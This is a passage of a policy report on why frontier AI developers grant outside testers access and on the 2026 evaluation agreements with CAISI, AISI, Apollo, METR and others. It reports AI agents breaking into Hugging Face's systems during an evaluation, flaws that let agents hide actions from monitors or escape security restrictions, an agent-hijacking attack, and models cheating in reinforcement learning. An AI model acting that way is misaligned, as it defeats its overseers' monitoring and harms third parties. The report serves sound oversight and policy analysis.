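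Outside testing also helps a company convince others of its claims about a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the results as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. This evidence is more useful to the company if a large customer requires it. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. Khan objects that there is no agreed way to measure two of the main risks, loss of human control and AI that speeds up its own development.

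A public body could offer companies a more believable assessment than an auditor that seems too close to them, provided that the body did not depend on developers' money. Companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. When OpenAI announced agreements with four private assessors in November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve team members and choose which staff they spoke to.

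### One test for several countries

A developer that sells its models worldwide may have to satisfy many governments, each with its own test. OpenAI asks for common standards so that an audit in one jurisdiction counts in others, and for a US federal law that overrides state laws on the same risks. Others in the industry want something similar. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

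Chemical companies already have an arrangement of this kind. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods. Governments have done little of this for frontier AI, so the prospect has led companies to lobby but not yet to share models. Khan notes that the EU's code of practice, the American state laws and the companies' voluntary commitments all use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. Someone would have to reconcile these before one test could meet every set of requirements.

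### Legal cover for cooperation between rivals

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, such as agreements to fix prices or hold back products. Safety cooperation can look similar, especially if it delays a release. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused four developers of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

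An article in Lawfare argued in March 2026 that fear of antitrust cases discourages useful work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had made a similar argument for joint testing and shared information. The main example is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, they used only models that were already public, and the Lawfare article suggested that antitrust concerns may stand in the way of going further. That may be so, but each company would have had commercial reasons to keep its unreleased models from a rival anyway.

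American companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute complains in *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed a bill to fill part of the gap. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Schiff's office, describes it as a targeted affirmative defence. Someone could still sue a company, but it would have a defence if it had cooperated in good faith and only to address an AI security risk that the bill covers. The bill would also allow limited joint delays if the companies notify the Justice Department in writing, according to *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*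 by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach the exemption to annual defence legislation.

It is unclear how much the companies want this protection. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked for legal certainty so that developers could share threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents. Three months later, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei did want a "narrow waiver".

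Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the demand for an exemption a ruse. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the worry is that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model can go on sale.

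Companies probably need little extra antitrust protection to share test methods or incident reports, but much more to agree on a delay. In 2014, the two federal agencies stated that exchanging technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that this statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or on release dates. Rivals already exchange information when it protects them all. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect attempts to copy their models.

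A safety body can reduce companies' antitrust risk by dealing with each one separately and publishing methods and warnings that all of them can use, but it cannot grant them immunity. If it passed one company's release plans to another, a court might treat it as a participant in a cartel. The US Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration in advance, and the head of its antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, has promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. A company that sells in Europe and Asia would want similar assurances from regulators there.

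### The hope of avoiding stricter rules

In May 2026, the White House was considering an order that might have required a formal government review of new models. Sources at the leading companies told Axios, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, that they were cooperating with the effort. Axios wrote that the developers saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". In the same week, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The timing fits Axios's explanation, but the sources were anonymous and also gave another motive, getting defensive cyber tools sooner to the people who need them.

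Similarly, the companies accepted outside auditors as part of the White House accord, which *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) described as an attempt to sidestep new government rules.

Developers do not all fear the same rules. OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse a release. The threat of a government veto might therefore persuade OpenAI to cooperate, but it would be unlikely to sway Anthropic, which already supports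 one.

This inducement also works only while a company thinks a law is coming and can still be avoided. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out that the accord does not change companies' commercial incentives.

The threat has grown since then. In November, the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But voluntary cooperation may gain companies less than they hoped. Broadband Breakfast reports that the sponsors of a House bill that would have overridden some state AI laws are rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive.

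### A simple model of the decision

A company should share a model if *B* > *D* + *p* × *L*, where *B* is everything it gains from the tester, *D* is what it loses by delaying the release, *p* is the probability that sharing will cause a leak, and *L* is what it would lose from a leak. The probability *p* includes only the risk that sharing adds, because the model might leak from the company's own staff anyway.

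All the numbers in the following example are invented. A week's delay costs the company $20m, and a leak would cost it $10bn.

| Length of test | Chance of a leak | Cost of delay | Expected leak loss | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.1% | $20m | $10m | $30m |
| One day | 0.1% | $2.9m | $10m | $12.9m |
| One week | 0.01% | $20m | $1m | $21m |
| One day | 0.01% | $2.9m | $1m | $3.9m |

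If a safety body's help is worth $10m to the company, the company will refuse the first three offers and accept the last. For the company to accept the terms in the first row, the body would have to make its help more than three times as valuable. It may be unable to, since it cannot produce more intelligence or customers at will. But it can prepare its tests in advance, run them alongside the company's own final checks and work on the company's premises. Making testing cheaper and safer can therefore persuade the company as effectively as offering larger rewards. In this example the body has to improve both speed and security, because neither is enough alone.

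The model leaves out harm to other people. If a thief used a stolen AI model to attack a hospital, the developer would suffer only part of the harm, so a safety body should protect an AI model better than the developer's own interest requires.

Companies that give testers access also risk accidents during testing. In August 2026, OpenAI described incidents in the test environments of AISI and of Irregular, a security company. Irregular had meant to isolate its tests from the internet but had misconfigured the environment. A developer will now want to know how a tester contains the model during tests, as well as how the tester protects the model file.

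### Damaging findings and control over publication

Testers may also find something that the company would rather the public did not know. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test has a 5 per cent chance of a finding that would cost the company $500m in lost sales and lawsuits, an expected cost of $25m. Even with a one-day test and good security, the benefit needed to justify testing rises from $3.9m to $28.9m, almost as much as for the slow and risky test.

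A company can avoid the cost of an unfavourable report by insisting on a right to block publication. But a favourable report then means little, because readers know they would never have seen an unfavourable one. If $8m of the test's $10m benefit came from having a result that others believe, the veto would leave only $2m, and the company would have no reason to take the test. A company that mainly wants to find its own flaws doesn't need others to believe the result, so it will prefer secrecy.

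A better bargain is to let the company fix a flaw before the tester publishes it. If this cut the cost of a bad finding to $50m, the expected cost would be $2.5m and the company would need a benefit of about $6.4m, so it would agree. OpenAI's recent agreements are roughly of this type. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential material but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which lets readers judge how far to trust a clean result.

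A company could still use confidentiality redactions to hide bad news, since it usually knows best what is commercially sensitive and also has the most to hide. A safety body could publish a list of its planned tests before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that readers could easily see if a result was missing.

Companies that expect a bad result have the most reason to refuse testing, so the models a voluntary body sees may be safer than average. But if most developers accept testing, a refusal starts to look suspicious, which puts some pressure on the rest to accept.

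### Rivals who do not share

Delay is expensive largely because a competitor may release first and take customers. Suppose $15m of the $20m weekly cost comes from customers lost this way. If rivals accept the same week of testing, the company's cost of delay falls to $5m, and the benefit it needs falls from $30m to $15m. Each company might therefore be willing to share if the others did, but unwilling to go first.

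A company can avoid acting alone by promising to act only if its competitors do the same. In a similar statement, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. That expectation is not a binding promise, and it depends on a way of checking rivals that does not yet exist.

Companies have also matched each other's promises on access. After Anthropic pledged in September to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of that pledge. Matching works badly when nobody has defined what the companies must match, and "employee-level access" can be interpreted in many ways.

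A safety body could write the terms of an agreement and hold the signed promises until enough companies had joined. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so the agreement might take effect when four had signed. If it required all five, any one of them could block it. Once the agreement was in effect, the body could confirm that each company had handed over its model on time, without telling the others what the tests found.

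An agreement to give testers access is also easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down, because it does not by itself limit what anyone sells. It becomes harder to defend if the companies also agree not to release their models until testing ends. A conditional promise does not bind companies outside the group, and the developers of strong open-weight models may see little reason to join.

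### How the Hugging Face intrusion changed the incentives

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI allowed two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate this serious failure, which it might otherwise have investigated alone. According to Mother Jones, the three at first had only two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

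The incident gave companies more reason to want a credible outside assessment. Eastland linked growing public fears to the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and cited a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI rules. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

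The intrusion also strengthened the case for earlier and deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the problem supports it. A safety body that asks only for a few days of access before release would miss this kind of failure.

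It is harder to say how much of the later access the incident caused. ITPro presents the four November agreements as a response to pressure, and OpenAI says they support its commitments under the White House accord. But OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years, and Altman's pledge followed Anthropic's. The California lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted the agreements, because it came at about the same time and they had probably taken weeks to negotiate.

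The incident also gave companies a reason to be cautious, because it began in an evaluation and later incidents occurred in outside testers' own environments. Public pressure after an accident does not last, so a safety body should have an agreement ready, with the tests and security terms settled, that a company can sign within days.

### What an international body would have to borrow

| Inducement | Who can supply it | What an international body would need from its members |
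|---|---|---|
| Secret knowledge of threats | Governments | Intelligence and cleared staff |
| Skilled testing | Any organisation with the experts | Money for staff and computing power |
| A result that others believe | Any tester with a reputation for independence | Secure funding and freedom to publish |
| One test for several countries | Governments and regulators acting together | A commitment to accept its reports |
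| Legal cover for cooperation | Legislatures, courts and competition authorities | Assurances from each large market |
| A chance of avoiding stricter rules | Governments able to make those rules | A believable plan to legislate if companies refuse |

An international body could build its own testing skill and reputation. It would depend on others for the rest, and intelligence would be the hardest to get. Governments share secrets with only a few allies, and members will be less willing to contribute as the membership grows. If only people cleared by the government supplying the intelligence could see it, the other members would have to trust conclusions they could not check. An American developer might also ask why it should go through an international body for intelligence that CAISI could provide directly.

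Members cannot easily support the body by threatening stricter rules either. The EU can already fine a company that withholds access, while most other members have smaller markets and would find it harder to pressure a developer. If the United States opposes new rules, a threat from the remaining members may be weak.

Mutual acceptance of tests is more promising, because no country can offer it alone. If ten governments each ran a separate one-day test on the example's terms, one after another, the company would need benefits worth about $39m to accept them all. A single test accepted by all ten would reduce that to $3.9m. The members could begin with one type of test that their experts already agree on, and promise not to ask a company to repeat it.

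## The voluntary agreements that give access today

Each current agreement is between a developer and either one government's institute or a private testing organisation. No international body appears to have one. The agreements differ in how much the tester can see and when, who may publish the results, and how either party can leave. The terms on publication and exit get less attention than depth of access, but they determine whether a tester can report a bad result and still have access to models the following year.

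### From the Bletchley pledge to the first memoranda

In November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A group of governments and companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, agreed there that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. They set no deadline and did not define access. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Two months later, Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch.

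At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. They promised much less about outside testing, saying only that they would consider external evaluations "as appropriate", whether by independent testers, their home governments or other bodies those governments approved. An international body run by other governments would fit this wording most easily if the company's own government approved it.

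Twelve companies went on to publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. New laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account. Testers can check a company against its framework, but the framework does not give them access to the company's models.

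The American institute obtained firmer promises in August 2024, when it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda are written statements of intent that usually cannot be enforced in court. The two companies promised access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the American and British institutes had published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. These first tests under the agreements included a finding unfavourable to Anthropic, as the institutes reported that they could get round most of the built-in safeguards they tried on the Claude model.

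### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The American institute, now called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, says the government had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI action plan. CAISI therefore has agreements with five of the leading American developers. The May announcement did not include Meta, which signed the White House accord in September.

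The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do other research on them. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and staff from other parts of the US government can take part through a group of specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce. This is much more access than customers get, but NIST does not mention access to weights, training data or company records.

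By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first memoranda. Some were of unreleased models, but NIST does not say how many, or how many different models the evaluations covered. The total may also include CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without an agreement.

NIST's announcement also omits how long CAISI has with each model, who may publish the results and how a company can withdraw. NIST did say that the government wants the arrangement to produce voluntary product improvements and an understanding of AI capabilities and the state of international competition. An international body could offer companies the product improvements. But it could hardly promise one member government an advantage over another, so it should not expect to copy CAISI's terms unchanged.

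### AISI's arrangements in Britain

AISI has tested models by agreement since 2023, but less is publicly known about the terms of those agreements than about the tests. The British government published legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both are mainly about using AI in public services and the economy, and include cooperation with AISI as one item among several.

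The institute's research memorandum with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, is for joint research rather than pre-release testing. Google DeepMind said it would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two would publish joint reports. The topics included how to monitor a model's reasoning, how models affect people's emotional wellbeing and what AI might do to the economy. Pre-release testers have a few days or weeks to look for dangers in one product. Under a research agreement, both sides have longer to work on a shared question, and a disappointing result does not delay a launch. The memorandum is the closest existing precedent for the AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues. But a developer can give researchers broad access under such an agreement and still withhold its newest model.

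Even when AISI gets a model early, it may not have time to check the final version. After testers found a problem with the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the company said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. A safety body could avoid this by negotiating a second, shorter period of access after any repair, so that it tests the version customers will receive.

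### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can study a model long before the usual pre-release tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment.

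Both companies had already tried something similar on a small scale. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

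On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in a post titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In a passage that ITPro quotes, the company promises access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each organisation's access depends on its task.

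Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed published terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control of them or their successors. If all six work full time, that is about 24 person-months of work, compared with at most six weeks for the two researchers in the summer pilot. OpenAI has given Apollo four claims to check: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can see checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring records, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may also withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property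 reasons.

METR has more freedom to choose what to look for. It will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, which can also teach it to cheat. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's promise that METR will set its own priorities within that run. METR may query checkpoints and read transcripts from training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's monitors. The agreement for a second study, on whether the monitors work, was only preliminary. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, when it asked for roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee would have.

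Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and similar faults after training. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work from early December. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models with their full reasoning text, including at least one model used only inside OpenAI. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organisations intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

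Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and it is probably better to count it as technical help than as independent testing. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

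Critics complained that the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees who have something worrying to report. OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

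OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The companies also reasonably fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, as CNA notes. That fear can justify escorts and company-owned computers, but it is a weaker reason for restricting which employees an evaluator may talk to, because the evaluators have already promised confidentiality and OpenAI checks their reports before publication.

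Anthropic's progress since its pledge is harder to judge. Boise State Public Radio cites a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development as an example of what outside evaluators have revealed. This may be the report whose redactions Liam Byrne raised with the British prime minister. Anthropic has therefore let outsiders examine sensitive matters and allowed some findings to be published, but neither account shows that the evaluator had the same access as an employee.

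### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its four layers of control include a company's internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories face no penalty if they ignore the accord and have no duty to publish the audits.

An audit under the accord mainly checks whether a company has controls and follows them. It need not involve any new test of a model, and it gives neither CAISI nor a foreign institute a right of access. A safety body could still ask a company for the auditor's report. The company might share the report more readily than it would share an unreleased model, because the report already exists and costs nothing more to produce.

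OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to the accord, but Mowshowitz observes that its post does not mention Altman's much stronger pledge, and he takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from it. If he is right, a company can replace a precise promise to the public with a vague one to a government. The timing also fits a kinder explanation, since the accord's deadline for appointing an auditor was only six weeks away and a company short of time would naturally begin with limited pilots.

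### The terms compared

In the table, "not announced" marks terms that the parties have left out of their public announcements and may be keeping secret.

| Arrangement | Access | Timing | Who may publish | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with five American developers | Models, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release | Not announced | Not announced |
| AISI with several developers, for testing | Varies, sometimes with safety filters off | Before release in some cases | AISI publishes some results; full terms not announced | Developer can withhold the next model |
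| AISI with Google DeepMind, for research | Proprietary models, data and ideas | Continuing | Both, in joint reports | Not announced |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Agreed models, checkpoints, data and staff | Four months | Apollo, after redactions | Pilot expires |
| OpenAI with METR | Checkpoints and records of one training run | Not announced | METR, after redactions | Not announced |
| OpenAI with Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce, after redactions, but nothing on internal-only models | Pilot expires |
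| OpenAI with Goodfire | Internals of models during training | Not announced | Goodfire, though mainly for OpenAI's staff | Not announced |
| White House Accord | Whatever the company's auditor needs | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | No duty to publish | No penalty for leaving |

None of the parties has announced a notice period. A developer can therefore leave most of these arrangements simply by not sending its next model. The public may learn of it only from journalists, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos. A pilot with a fixed end date is clearer, but the tester has to ask the company for another one soon after publishing its findings.

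A safety body could ask for an agreement that renews automatically unless one side gives, say, six months' notice and a public reason. The company would still be free to leave, but it would have to do so openly, which matters because a voluntary agreement has few other sanctions.

### What the agreements have produced

The clearest results of these agreements are repairs to security flaws. CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. Early access had helped CAISI understand the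 design, but it carried out the attack on the released product.

The METR and Redwood pilot found flaws that no customer could have found. One would have allowed OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another could have let its coding agents escape their security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Two people found these problems in three weeks, which suggests that embedded work is worthwhile even at a small scale.

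A tester with access may still receive more material than it can properly analyse. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If the three had stayed longer than six days, they could have checked more of the agents' work by hand.

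Outsiders have also reviewed companies' arguments without testing a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. It considers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claims, and whether METR agreed with them. METR knew some of the unpublished evidence from other work with the company, but it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. Such a review requires few resources and can expose weak reasoning, though a company that wanted to mislead could choose what the reviewer sees.

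These agreements have a weaker record of preventing releases. In the best-known case of a company holding back a model for safety reasons, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own tests. CAISI and AISI may have influenced other launches privately. The public evidence suggests that the agreements help companies release safer versions of models they had already decided to release.

### How far a tester is free to criticise

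A tester's freedom to publish depends partly on its contract. OpenAI's terms for outside testers became more open between June and November 2026. In June, METR (2026) noted at the start of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because it drew on sensitive information. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

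Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI may still remove the evidence behind a finding, so other scientists may be unable to check it. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce will list the access requests that OpenAI declined, and it can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report.

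The worst restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Embedded evaluators are valuable largely because they can study such models. Transluce may find a serious problem in one and be able to tell only the company and its board committee. The committee could act, but governments and other developers, who might have a similar model, would not learn of the danger from Transluce.

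Contracts cannot deal with every pressure on a tester. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent testing written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. Transluce will use the standard to report the conditions of its work. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who is assessing his sister's AI company when she offers him a job with shares and four times his salary. The evaluator fears that without a glowing report he will get neither the job nor another invitation to test. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting work, and that no such standard can remove the fear of losing future access.

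The gaps in employment rules are fairly easy to close. OpenAI's November post has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a safety body could write stricter rules. The fear of losing access is more serious because a tester might choose a milder word or drop a line of inquiry, and readers would never know. Even a public institute like AISI, which does not need a developer's money, has reason to fear losing access, because it recruits staff partly by offering them early access to models.

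Testers who criticise a developer do not always lose their access, however, at least while the company is under public pressure to accept outside scrutiny. METR and Redwood published their criticism of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR less than four weeks later. AISI has published harsh findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These cases cannot show how much criticism testers held back. The real test of a voluntary agreement would be a recommendation to cancel a launch, which developers may tolerate less easily than a report on a flaw they have already fixed.

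Several testers would be harder to silence than one. Apollo and Transluce would still have access if OpenAI shut out METR, and could notice the change. But OpenAI sets different terms for each tester, as Mother Jones complains, and could favour the most agreeable. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. A safety body could reduce the risk of favouritism by asking for the same basic publication rights for all testers, even where their tasks require different access.

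### Passing access from one institute to another

When a company gives one institute access to a model, the institute's partners do not automatically get access too. Institutes can share their methods most easily, because these contain none of the developer's secrets. They can also share results if the developer agrees. In 2024, AISI shared the results of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet test with the American institute under an agreement between the two governments, as Anthropic itself announced. In joint tests later that year, both institutes worked with the models directly.

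The ten members of the international network have shared less with each other. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that any of them could have downloaded. They learned a good deal about how differences in testing method change a model's score, but they did not have to work out how to share a secret model, which an international body would have to do.

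CAISI's 2026 agreements make it easy to bring in other American agencies, but NIST announced no such arrangement for foreign institutes. If CAISI runs a test in a classified environment, most of the network would not be able to see the details, even with the company's consent. In September the American government asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, which showed that a government can stop sharing even between close allies.

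An international body would do better to ask the developer for what it needs than to hope that a national institute will pass it on. The easiest clause to add to an existing agreement might let AISI or CAISI give the body a summary of each test, including the method, the score and any serious warning. A second clause could let the body send its own tests for the national institute to run. The body would see the model's answers without direct access to the model, much as researchers do when a developer runs their programs for them. It would depend on the institute's honesty and schedule.

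### Chinese developers

No Chinese developer is publicly known to give a foreign safety body access to a model before release. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, signed the Seoul commitments, so at least one leading Chinese company has accepted in principle that outside evaluations matter. AISI did not need the developers' cooperation to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because the weights were public.

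Chinese companies submit models to their own authorities. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were questioning models from large companies and start-ups before approving them, mainly to check their answers on politically sensitive subjects. The assessment is compulsory and reveals little about whether a model can plan a cyberattack, but it means that Chinese developers already have staff and procedures for letting outsiders question a model before launch.

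An international body might find it easier to get early access to open-weight models than to closed ones. A developer about to publish its weights would lose only some publicity and a short lead over competitors if a tester leaked them a week early. A week of testing before release would also benefit the public more than it would for a closed model, because nobody can withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them. The harder obstacle is probably political, since a Chinese company would need to trust a body whose best-equipped members are American allies, and the Chinese government would have to allow the access.

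## How a company's home government can stop or restore access

A safety body can lose access that a developer has agreed to give if the developer's home government objects. The US government did so twice in 2026. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and in September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. It relented both times after about two and a half weeks, counting the second case from the first press report. AISI sometimes has less than a week to test a model before launch, so an interruption that long can take up all of its testing time.

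### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer whose model qualifies can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

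According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days and that the government would review only models with a significant jump in cyber abilities. The order puts no duty on companies and, under its terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence.

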